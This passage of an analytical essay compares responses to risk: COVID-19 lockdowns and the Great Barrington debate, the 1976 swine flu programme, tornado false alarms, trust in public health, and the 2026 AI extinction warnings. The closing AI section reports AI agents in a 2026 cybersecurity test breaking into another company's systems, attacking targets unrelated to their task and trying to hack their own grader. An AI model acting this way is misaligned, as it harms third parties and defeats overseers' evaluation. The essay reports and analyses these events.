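The evidence on mental health is mixed. Damian Santomauro and colleagues (2021) estimated that cases of major depression and of anxiety disorders each rose by more than a quarter worldwide in 2020. The increases were largest where infections were high and people moved around least, so both the virus and the isolation may have contributed. Ying Sun and colleagues (2023) reviewed 137 studies that had followed the same people since before the pandemic and found almost no average change in anxiety and only a small worsening of depression. Such an average can hide severe harm to a minority, such as people confined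 with a violent partner.

### Visiting and worship

Most of the harm from visiting bans came from rules, although some care homes closed to visitors before the government advised it. The UK Inquiry's report on social care, published in October 2026, found that the restrictions did "immense" harm, according to *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (Marsden, 2026). More than 43,000 people in British care homes died with the virus between March 2020 and July 2022, so the homes had a strong reason to keep infection out. But a rule meant to prolong residents' lives could keep someone with a year or two to live apart from their family for most of that time. In its earlier report on health care, the Inquiry accepted that visiting restrictions in hospitals may be unavoidable but wanted visits "facilitated as far as possible", according to Newswav's *Government’s ‘stay at home’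 messaging may have cost thousands of lives*.

Governments also restricted worship, and two courts found that they had gone too far. In November 2020 the US Supreme Court blocked a New York rule that limited services in the worst-hit areas to 10 people, while shops classed as essential had no such limit. In March 2021 a Scottish judge ruled that closing churches was disproportionate. Neither court denied that indoor services could spread the virus, but the governments struggled to explain why milder rules, like those for shops, would not have been enough.

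### The Great Barrington Declaration

On 4 October 2020 Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard published the Great Barrington Declaration. It proposed "focused protection", under which people at low risk would live normally and build up immunity through infection while society protected the vulnerable. Ten days later 80 researchers replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum.

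The Declaration started from the harms of lockdowns, such as missed cancer screening, fewer childhood vaccinations and lost schooling, which fell hardest on the poor. The Memorandum also described lockdowns as damaging, but it criticised governments for wasting the time lockdowns gave them. It called for suppressing the virus and then containing outbreaks by testing, tracing and isolating. Britain lacked the capacity to do this. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, which covers the Inquiry's November 2026 report, describes a system that was unprepared at the start and gave too little financial and practical help to people told to isolate.

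The Declaration also said that the old and infirm were more than a thousand times as likely to die as the young. This was correct, and the antibody surveys suggest an even larger difference between a child and a ninety-year-old. The Memorandum replied that younger people could suffer long-lasting illness, and that enough infections among them could overwhelm hospitals for everyone. Tens of millions of infections would produce many patients even if each person's risk were small.

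The two documents disagreed more about immunity. The Declaration said every population would eventually reach herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that infections stop growing, with or without a vaccine. The Memorandum said there was no evidence that infection gave lasting protection. Infection usually did protect people well against severe disease, but many caught the virus again, especially after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021. The timing of vaccines mattered more than how long immunity lasted. The first vaccine trial results came on 9 November 2020, five weeks after the Declaration, and Britain began vaccinating a month later. Anyone infected that autumn to build up immunity took a risk that waiting a few months for a vaccine would have greatly reduced. The vaccine's success was not certain in October, but large trials were under way, and the Memorandum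 expected vaccines within months.

The plan depended mainly on protecting the vulnerable while the virus spread among everyone else. The Declaration suggested that nursing homes use staff who were already immune, test often and rotate staff less, and that retired people have groceries delivered and meet relatives outdoors. The Memorandum answered that the vulnerable made up as much as 30% of the population in some regions, and that isolating so many people for so long was impossible and unethical.

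The numbers support the Memorandum. About 12 million people in Britain were over 65. If 5% of those infected died, a fairly low figure for that age group before vaccines, each additional 10% of the group infected would mean 60,000 more deaths. Shielding would have had to prevent almost all infections among them, which would have been difficult because many older people live with younger relatives or need daily care. Sweden tried to protect its elderly while the virus circulated. Its official commission concluded in December 2020 that the attempt had failed and that the general spread of the virus was the most important reason for the deaths in care homes.

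Paton, a critic of the Inquiry, unintentionally strengthens this objection in *The Covid Inquiry has a care home blindspot* (2026). Paton cites research from England and Wales which found that patients discharged from hospital accounted for only a small proportion of care-home outbreaks, and says that testing people without symptoms did little to prevent outbreaks. If so, most infections probably came from the surrounding community, and testing, one of the Declaration's main tools, offered little protection. Paton thinks that staffing and quality of care mattered more, and governments could have improved these under any policy.

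Supporters of the Declaration reply that no government seriously tried focused protection, and that lockdown did not keep the virus out of care homes either. Both points have some force, but neither shows that homes could have kept the virus out with far more infection in the community. Gupta (2023) continued to oppose national lockdowns in her evidence to the UK Inquiry, *Witness Statement of Professor Sunetra Gupta*.

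### The UK Inquiry's verdict

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* on political decisions, published in November 2025, called the response of the four UK governments "too little, too late". Hallett described February 2020 as a lost month. She wrote that the Inquiry did not advocate national lockdowns and that governments should avoid them if at all possible, but that by 23 March ministers' own failures had left them no choice. The *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* rejects the criticism that the lockdown was wrong.

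Hallett was harsher about the response in the autumn, because by then governments had better data and ample warning. The Inquiry thought a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in England in late September or early October might have shortened or even prevented the one that began on 5 November. Scotland acted quickly with strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn, though not in the winter.

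News coverage concentrated on the claim in the Module 2 report's executive summary that modelling "has established" that a lockdown a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. The head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, objected in a letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026). The wording hid the uncertainty, and the summary misdescribed what the model had compared. Neil Ferguson, whose evidence supplied the figure, confirmed that the model had moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the legal lockdown a week earlier.

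The Inquiry's secretary replied that "established" was too definitive, but kept the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives because it rested on all the evidence (Connah, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*). Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further and accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*).

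Earlier action could plausibly have saved many lives, given how fast infections were doubling. But the model moved both the advice and the legal order earlier, so its figure of 23,000 doesn't isolate the effect of the legal order. The figure fits better with Hallett's other argument, that earlier measures short of lockdown might have made lockdown unnecessary.

UnHerd (2025) complained that the Inquiry would not consider peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. The findings of that research are too divided to overturn the Inquiry's conclusion, but they do make it too strong to say that lockdowns "undoubtedly" saved lives, if "lockdowns" means the legal orders rather than the fall in contact between people.

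### Macedo and Lee on costs and dissent

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, argues that American institutions ignored the costs of restrictions and stigmatised people who raised them. It points out that plans written before 2020 had doubted many of these measures. A 2019 WHO review for influenza, for example, found little good evidence for most of them and advised against quarantining people who had been exposed. The book also reports that, until vaccines arrived, COVID-19 deaths were not clearly lower in Democratic states than in Republican ones, although Democratic states kept stay-at-home orders in place for longer.

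Critical reviewers reply that the book makes too little allowance for the emergency of spring 2020, and that dissenters did get a hearing. The comparison of states is weak evidence because New York and New Jersey had severe outbreaks before their orders could take effect, and voluntary caution reduced the differences between states. The WHO review was about influenza, and South Korea controlled COVID-19 for much of 2020 with the tracing and quarantine that the review had advised against.

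The charge about dissent is partly right. Four days after the Great Barrington Declaration appeared, Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), sent an email calling for a "quick and devastating published take down" of its premises. An official who controls research funding should not treat a policy dispute that way, even if the premises are weak. But the Declaration's authors had met the US health secretary the day after they published it, so officials had not shut them out. One of those authors, Jay Bhattacharya, became director of the NIH in 2025.

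The Inquiry defends the lockdown, but its findings support Macedo and Lee on costs. Hallett found that none of the four governments had examined the lockdown's wider effects seriously enough, including the effect of closing schools. CRAE's *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* notes that the former minister Michael Gove told the Inquiry the government "did not pay enough attention" to children. A government that imposes restrictions without weighing their costs can still be right to do so, but partly by luck, and it will not know when to lift them.

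### A judgement by measure and period

In March 2020 the case for limiting gatherings and closing venues and schools for some weeks was strong wherever the virus was spreading fast. Infections were doubling every few days, there were few tests, and hospitals in Italy were already overwhelmed. Britain's stay-at-home order was defensible given what ministers knew on 23 March, though it may have added little to the previous week's measures. The case for restrictions weakened as infections fell, and was always weakest for rules that kept people from meeting or exercising outdoors, where the virus spreads much less easily.

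The case for closing schools changed over the course of the pandemic. Denmark began reopening primary schools in April 2020 without a resurgence, so other countries had evidence they could use by the summer. American districts that kept schools remote for most of the following school year, while nearby bars and restaurants were open, probably did more harm than good. England's closure in January 2021 is easier to defend, because the more transmissible Alpha variant was filling hospitals and vaccination had begun.

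Restrictions in general probably did the most good per week in the winter of 2020–21. A person who avoided infection in January 2021 could be vaccinated by spring, so the delay often prevented a death outright. By the second half of 2021, most older people in rich countries had been offered a vaccine, and the same restrictions did much less good. England got through the Omicron wave without another lockdown. The Inquiry counts more than 30,000 UK deaths between November 2021 and June 2022 and considers the approach risky, since a more severe variant would have been disastrous. But a government that kept strict rules in case a new variant appeared would never have lifted them.

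Long bans on visiting care homes are the hardest to justify. A short ban was reasonable in March 2020, when homes had neither tests nor enough protective equipment. Once they had both, relatives could take the same precautions as care workers, and refusing to let a dying resident's family visit prevented very few infections.

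## Political incentives and the effect of false alarms

A government that does too little about a danger and later does too much may be badly informed. It may also be responding to what voters reward and punish, which can change sharply once a disaster becomes visible.

### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party did better where relief spending rose, and a doubling of relief in a county was associated with a gain of roughly 0.3 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on votes.

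Yet preparedness was a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by $49.4 million. Each extra dollar therefore avoided about $7 of damage in that cycle, and about $15 once later cycles are included, after allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. From 1985 to 2004, however, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

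Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters respond this way. Relief is often paid to individuals, while a flood barrier protects everybody a little and may not be needed until the president has left office. Nobody sees the damage the barrier prevents, so the preparedness paradox also affects elections. Officials at the federal disaster agency told the researchers that criticism after an earthquake in 1989 and a hurricane in 1992 had focused on failures to help victims, and that this had pushed the agency further towards relief.

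The $15 is an average for projects the government chose to fund, so additional projects might do less good. The study covers natural disasters, many of which return to the same places every few years. Pandemics are rarer, which probably makes the political reward for preparing even smaller.

### Avoiding blame

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Suppose a minister thinks only about blame. Let U be the blame for failing to act if the disaster comes, O the blame for acting if it does not, and *p* the probability of the disaster. Acting is the safer choice for the minister if

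p × U > (1 − p) × O, which means p > O ÷ (O + U)

People will usually forgive a minister for missing a danger that most of them had not noticed either. If the blame for failing to act is no greater than the blame for a false alarm, a minister trying to avoid blame will not impose a protective measure until disaster is more likely than not. When television shows overwhelmed hospitals in a neighbouring country, the blame for failing to act may rise to 19 times the blame for a false alarm, and the minister will then act once the chance of disaster exceeds 5%. Neither threshold depends on how many lives the measure would save or what it would cost, so the first can easily be too high for the public good and the second too low.

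This is a simplification, since ministers also care about doing the right thing, but early polling fits it fairly well. Damien Bol and colleagues (2021) compared people in 15 European countries who answered a survey just before their country locked down in spring 2020 with those who answered just after. They found that lockdown increased trust in government and support for the ruling party. Dominik Schraff (2021) found in Dutch data that trust rose with infections, and attributed this to people rallying behind their leaders in a crisis. On either account, a government that locked down in March 2020 had little reason to fear that voters would turn against it that month for doing so.

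### Following the neighbours

If ministers fear standing out, we would expect them to act when other governments do. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues studied when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted restrictions (*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, 2020). Almost 80% of these countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March 2020, although their outbreaks, hospitals and populations differed greatly.

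Sebhatu and colleagues modelled how quickly each country adopted a COVID-19 measure after its first case. Each earlier adoption by another country in the same region raised the rate of adoption by about 32%. A country's own death rate predicted adoption poorly, and the main results did not change when confirmed cases were used instead. Stronger democracies acted more slowly but responded more to what nearby countries did. The researchers suggest that copying other countries protects leaders from looking slow to act, and that some countries may have locked down too early or too late as a result.

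Copying can also be a sensible way to learn. In early March, a French or Spanish minister could learn more about the coming fortnight from Italy's hospitals than from domestic case counts. Neighbouring countries also faced related outbreaks because the virus crossed borders. Sebhatu and colleagues found that WHO's pandemic announcement on 11 March did not explain the pattern, but their data cannot show whether a government learned from its neighbours or was afraid to be different.

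Fear of blame also makes restrictions hard to lift. If a minister reopens schools and an outbreak follows, people can count the deaths and blame the minister, even if the outbreak would have happened anyway. The harm from another month of closure is spread across millions of children and may take years to appear. Lifting a rule can also look like admitting it was unnecessary. An expiry date helps, because somebody then has to argue for keeping the rule. Despite this pressure, much of Europe relaxed its restrictions in the summer of 2020, and governments can also copy one another's reopenings.

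### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill with flu. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the CDC found swine flu in four samples, including his. Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and hardly anyone under 50 had specific immunity to it.

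*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs what happened next from official files and interviews. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but by March nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else in the world. When the CDC's advisers met on 10 March, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures. One adviser, Russell Alexander, favoured waiting for more evidence before injecting people. The committee never settled what evidence would justify moving from stockpiling vaccine to mass vaccination.

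David Sencer, the CDC's director, combined the decisions to make the vaccine and to vaccinate the public in one memorandum, which gave his superiors about two weeks to decide. Only the first decision was urgent, because manufacturers had to buy the eggs in which they grew the vaccine. One of Sencer's staff remembered "a no-win situation" in which people would be angry if a pandemic came and they could not get vaccinated, and would accuse the CDC of crying wolf if it did not come. Sencer's superiors had even less freedom to refuse. A television reporter says in *Reflections*, the closing chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's book, that any hint of somebody blocking the memorandum would have been a big story. President Gerald Ford, who faced an election that November, announced in March that the government would vaccinate everyone. Neustadt and Fineberg were convinced that he wanted to protect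 public health and was not playing party politics.

No epidemic appeared that summer. Manufacturers could not get insurance, and the programme stalled until August, when Congress passed a law to deal with their liability. An outbreak of what later became known as legionnaires' disease had briefly revived the fear of swine flu and helped the law pass.

Vaccination began on 1 October. On 11 October three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died after being vaccinated at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programmes. A CDC official explained that among people aged 70 to 74, about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 die on any given day, so some will die soon after a vaccination by coincidence. Officials had expected such deaths but had not warned the public, partly because they feared that fewer people would get vaccinated. This is a good case for candour, since the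 figures would have been more convincing if the public had heard them before the deaths.

In November a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. More cases followed. Early data suggested that vaccination multiplied the risk by eleven, to about 1 in 105,000, with a risk of death of 1 in 2 million. Among 40 million people, those rates mean about 380 cases and 20 deaths. The benefits of vaccination would have far outweighed this harm in a severe pandemic, but no pandemic had occurred. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people.

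Making the vaccine was reasonable at the time, given even a small chance of another pandemic like that of 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg think the mistake was starting vaccinations without a second outbreak. Officials in sceptical states told them that their states could have vaccinated people within two months if the virus had returned. That may be optimistic, and flu can spread widely in two months. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar defend the decision to act and prefer to err towards over-reaction when lives are at stake. WHO's recommendation to wait looks wise in hindsight, but in *WHO Knows Best?*, Dehner (2010) attributes it to member states' limited capacity to produce vaccine.

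Once the programme was under way, Ford had no grounds for stopping it, because he had said publicly that nobody knew how likely a pandemic was, and his advisers kept telling him that one was still possible. Neustadt and Fineberg recommended agreeing at the start what evidence would change the plan, and how. The same approach would have suited COVID-19 restrictions.

*Swine flu of 1976* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2009) reports that the affair damaged the credibility of public health. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, politicians, doctors and journalists remembered a fiasco, and Sencer lost his job. They add that the effect on the general public seemed small, though nobody had good data on it.

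### The 2009 pandemic and the French masks

Another swine flu virus, H1N1, spread from North America in spring 2009, and WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. *Heading off the next pandemic* gives a worldwide toll of 18,500, compared with about a million or more in each of the 1957 and 1968 pandemics. The 18,500 figure includes only laboratory-confirmed deaths. Fatimah Dawood and colleagues (2012) later estimated about 284,000 deaths, most of them among people under 65. The pandemic was therefore much milder than governments had feared, but deadlier than its reputation suggests.

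In 2010 a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money, and some critics suspected the influence of drug companies. Two Canadian doctors quoted by Inside Story, an Australian magazine, instead blamed "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans" and said WHO had recently dropped severe disease from its definition of a pandemic. In 2011 a review for WHO chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 affair, found no wrongdoing but criticised the lack of a consistent way to measure severity. Governments whose plans depended on spread alone had no clear signal to scale back.

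France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine for about 65 million people because experts expected everyone to need two. One dose turned out to be enough for most adults, and fewer than one in ten French people got vaccinated. The government cancelled 50 million doses. Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister, faced parliamentary inquiries and years of ridicule.

At that time France also had about a billion surgical masks and 700 million FFP2 respirators, the European counterpart of N95s. When COVID-19 arrived, the country had about 117 million surgical masks for adults and no usable state reserve of FFP2s. Many French commentators blamed the Bachelot affair for making later ministers afraid to spend money on a pandemic that might never come.

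The timing supports this only in part. In 2013 the government made employers, including hospitals, responsible for their own FFP2 masks, and it did not replace the state's stock as it expired. This was soon enough after 2009 for the criticism to have influenced it. But the state still had about 750 million surgical masks at the end of 2017. In 2018 tests showed that most of them no longer met the standard, and officials ordered only 100 million replacements, although an expert group had indicated that about a billion were needed. Officials expected to be able to buy masks quickly in a crisis, and it was unclear who was responsible for the stock. The memory of 2009 probably made a large reserve harder to defend, but the decisions made in 2018 were the main reason the surgical stock ran down.

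### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, false alarms lead people to ignore a true one. Tornado warnings are a good test of this because forecasters issue many of them and about three-quarters are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After allowing for other differences, areas with a ratio one standard deviation higher had 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

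*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and did not find that false alarms made them less likely to respond to warnings. The actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter or other protective action, and was not correlated with the ratio people thought their county had. Surprisingly, those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act.

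Other research is just as divided. Lim and colleagues cite a study by Joseph Ripberger and others in which false alarms lowered trust in the weather service and people's intention to respond to future warnings. In an experiment on winter weather, reducing false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. A survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people did not know what share of their county's warnings were false alarms, but that this share still predicted how they responded. People may learn from experience without being able to estimate the share, or places with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects behaviour.

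Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, which are harder to misreport than past behaviour, so their result is better evidence of whether the effect exists. But they did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of what they had done, and most of the counties they studied had very high false-alarm ratios, which left less variation to study. Individual disasters do not settle whether the effect exists either. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the weather forecaster James Spann insists that false alarms killed people in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2011. Almost 80% of warnings there had been false, but that is close to the national average.

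A forecaster who warns less often will raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. Ripberger and colleagues found that missed tornadoes reduce trust too. Simmons and Sutter calculated that the weather service could not cut casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

Unlike tornado warnings, pandemic warnings come years apart, so the public has little chance to get used to them. A false pandemic warning can also cost billions, while a false tornado warning may only keep people in a cellar for ten minutes. Officials and ministers are more likely than the public to remember the last false alarm, because it may have ended a colleague's career. Under the blame rule, a false alarm raises O. The French case suggests that this can weaken preparation even if the public is still willing to listen to warnings.

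### Trust after COVID-19

Many Americans came to see the response to COVID-19 as excessive, although the pandemic was not a false alarm. In a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2025, 38% said there should have been fewer restrictions, 18% said more, and 44% said the level had been about right.

Trust in scientists fell but did not collapse. Pew found that 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, 73% in autumn 2023 and about three-quarters in 2024 and 2025. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries and found fairly high trust in most countries, but a single survey cannot show whether trust had fallen.

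In the United States, confidence in scientists fell mostly among Republicans, from 85% in April 2020 to 66% in autumn 2024. Among Democrats, it fell only from 91% to 88%. These figures do not show whether party loyalty or the restrictions caused the decline, because Republicans were also more likely to think the restrictions excessive. Some may have disliked the rules and so lost trust in the scientists who supported them, while others may have followed party leaders in distrusting the scientists and then objected to the rules.

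Gillian SteelFisher and colleagues (2023) asked more than 4,000 Americans why they trusted or distrusted public health agencies. The main reasons for low trust were that advice seemed politically influenced and inconsistent. Excessive restrictions also mattered, but less. These answers may be justifications after the fact, but they suggest that a government could have imposed the same rules and lost less trust if its advice had been clearer.

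Lockdowns do not explain the whole decline in trust in the CDC since 2020, because a more recent fall has little to do with over-reaction. The health research group KFF found that 63% of Americans trusted the CDC for reliable information on vaccines in September 2023, 50% in September 2025 and 47% in January 2026. Trust fell steeply among Democrats but changed little among Republicans, whose trust was already low. The drop came after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary in 2025 and dismissed the CDC's entire vaccine advisory committee that June.

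Failing to act can also reduce trust. Cevat Aksoy, Barry Eichengreen and Orkun Saka (2020) used surveys taken in about 140 countries before COVID-19 and found that people who had lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25 trusted their governments less for decades afterwards. The effect was greatest where governments had been weak at the time, and the researchers think a poor response had disappointed these people. There is no good estimate of how much trust governments lost by acting too late on COVID-19. But 18% of Americans wanted more restrictions, so not all disappointed people think the government did too much.

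### Vaccination and emergency powers

The share of American children starting school with both doses of measles vaccine fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25, and the share exempted from required vaccines reached a record 3.6%. Preventing measles outbreaks requires coverage of about 95%, and the United States had more than 2,200 cases in 2025, the most in over 30 years. Resentment of COVID-19 vaccine mandates probably contributed, but coverage has also fallen elsewhere for other reasons. In England, two-dose coverage at age five had already fallen from 88.6% in 2014–15 to 86.8% in 2019–20, and it fell further to 83.7% in 2024–25. Difficulty getting appointments explains some of England's decline.

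By 2023 at least 30 American states, mostly those with Republican legislatures, had also changed their laws to limit public health powers. In 2021 Pennsylvania voters approved a constitutional amendment that ends a governor's emergency declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. North Dakota barred state officials from requiring masks. Idaho went further in April 2025 with a law that stops most businesses, schools and public bodies from requiring vaccines or other medical treatment.

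These laws are the clearest lasting effect of perceived over-reaction, although partisanship determined where most of them passed. Some would do more harm than others in another pandemic. A time limit like Pennsylvania's still lets a governor act on the first day but makes politicians defend the measure three weeks later, which counters the tendency to leave restrictions in place. A ban like North Dakota's or Idaho's applies however deadly the next disease is, unless the legislature changes the law, which could take weeks and be too slow for a fast-growing epidemic.

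## The AI extinction warnings of 2026 and the response

The alarm over AI in September 2026 is unusually easy to trace because it began with one person on a known date, and pollsters surveyed Americans about AI before and after that date.

### A resignation on X

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added in the same thread that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

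*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first post had more than 150 million views within two days, though fewer people will have read it, because one person can view a post several times. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. This weakens the charge that such warnings are a sales pitch, at least in his case.

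Several people still in the industry backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, known as alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, also saw a meaningful risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. A senior Pentagon official rejected the warning as a doom loop.

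Coxon's main claim was about what AI researchers believe. The replies are good evidence that many of them do believe it, but weaker evidence that the belief is true. Colleagues hear the same arguments and read the same internal results, so their estimates are not independent. Researchers who thought Coxon was wrong also had less reason to reply, and some may have worried about looking careless.

### From signal to headlines

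In terms of social amplification, the signal was Coxon's statement of belief as an insider, not a report of an accident or a new measurement. However, people were prepared to take him seriously because in July OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, thinks his warning spread further than earlier ones partly because of this incident, worries about jobs and data centres, and how quickly Hubinger agreed.

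Coxon's colleagues were the first amplification stations. Hubinger's reply alone had over 40 million views by 10 September, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Television followed within a day, when Coxon appeared on CNN and Hinton on BBC Newsnight. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take the warning seriously. Forlini, who reports on AI, knew the warning had spread unusually far when an arts reporter asked her in a group chat what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

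Coxon gave no probability, and Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, six years after the end of the decade Coxon mentioned. Zeteo's headline left out such qualifications and said nine experts were warning that AI could kill everyone "very soon". One of the nine, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had written that he did not know his probabilities for literal extinction, though he thought AI could go badly for humanity in several ways.

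The risk may have been attenuated before it was amplified. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press but express fear in private. If so, the public had been hearing a softened version of insiders' views, which the posts partly corrected.

Forlini complained that Coxon offered no proof and nothing to act on. Coxon named no project to stop, proposed no law and published no documents showing negligence. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Research on fear appeals supports the complaint that he gave people nothing to do. Some of the missing detail came from another source three weeks later. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the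 company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Four days after Coxon resigned, his former chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In it, Amodei argues that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, in which a large group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei accepts that the break-in did minimal damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

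The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law would otherwise get in the way.
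3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei had not supported the pause that some researchers called for in 2023. He thinks nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their misbehaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the decision rule *p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, this is mainly a claim about *e*, the share of the loss that a delay would prevent.

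Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, to slow the commercial race, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf agrees that such a race is dangerous but does not want the companies to regulate themselves, and points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei made the proposal. Amodei writes that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that preserves everyone's position suits the leader best, which is a good reason for somebody else to set the pace, but it does not show whether a slower pace would be safer.

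### The sceptics' reply

In *Some of All Fears*, one of the fullest replies, Sharp (2026) calls anxiety about AI rational but the reaction to Coxon "absurd and irresponsible". Sharp would treat people at the leading AI companies as fringe activists who are sometimes right and often wrong.

Part of the argument concerns specific routes to disaster. Making a biological weapon that kills billions would be very difficult. Several people must approve a nuclear launch. Most large companies and financial institutions keep backups that are physically disconnected from networks, so an attack could not easily wipe out everyone's bank records. These points are useful because people can check them, and they show that some popular scenarios leave out the hard steps. They cannot rule out routes that nobody has listed, though a warning without a specific route is also very hard to test.

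Sharp also argues that these people have a record of false alarms. In 2019 Amodei and others, then at OpenAI, thought a text generator called GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and it now looks harmless. In 2025 Amodei warned that within five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs and push unemployment to 20%. The GPT-2 case is a reason to discount Amodei's judgement somewhat, but it is too early to call the jobs forecast a false alarm.

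Sharp also describes the fears as unfalsifiable. That is mostly true of a 10% chance of extinction, because humanity would probably survive even if the estimate were correct. Amodei's warning about a botnet is easier to test because it has a date. He will have been wrong if evaluators find that a group of the best AI agents still cannot do what he described by September 2027.

### New alarm or old worry

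Most Americans who worry about AI did so before they heard of Coxon. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five national surveys that recruited people at random. In the Pew Research Center's survey from late June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the first group was about twice as large as the second. Pew had already found 52% in 2023, so most of the rise in concern came soon after the release of ChatGPT.

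The best way to detect new alarm is to repeat the same question. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,277 adults online whether AI was having a negative effect on society, in a poll that ended on 20 September. The result was 39%, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question began in March, according to Reuters's *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The margin of error was 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the *change* between them is larger, because both figures are uncertain:

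√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

A rise of 3 points could therefore be chance.

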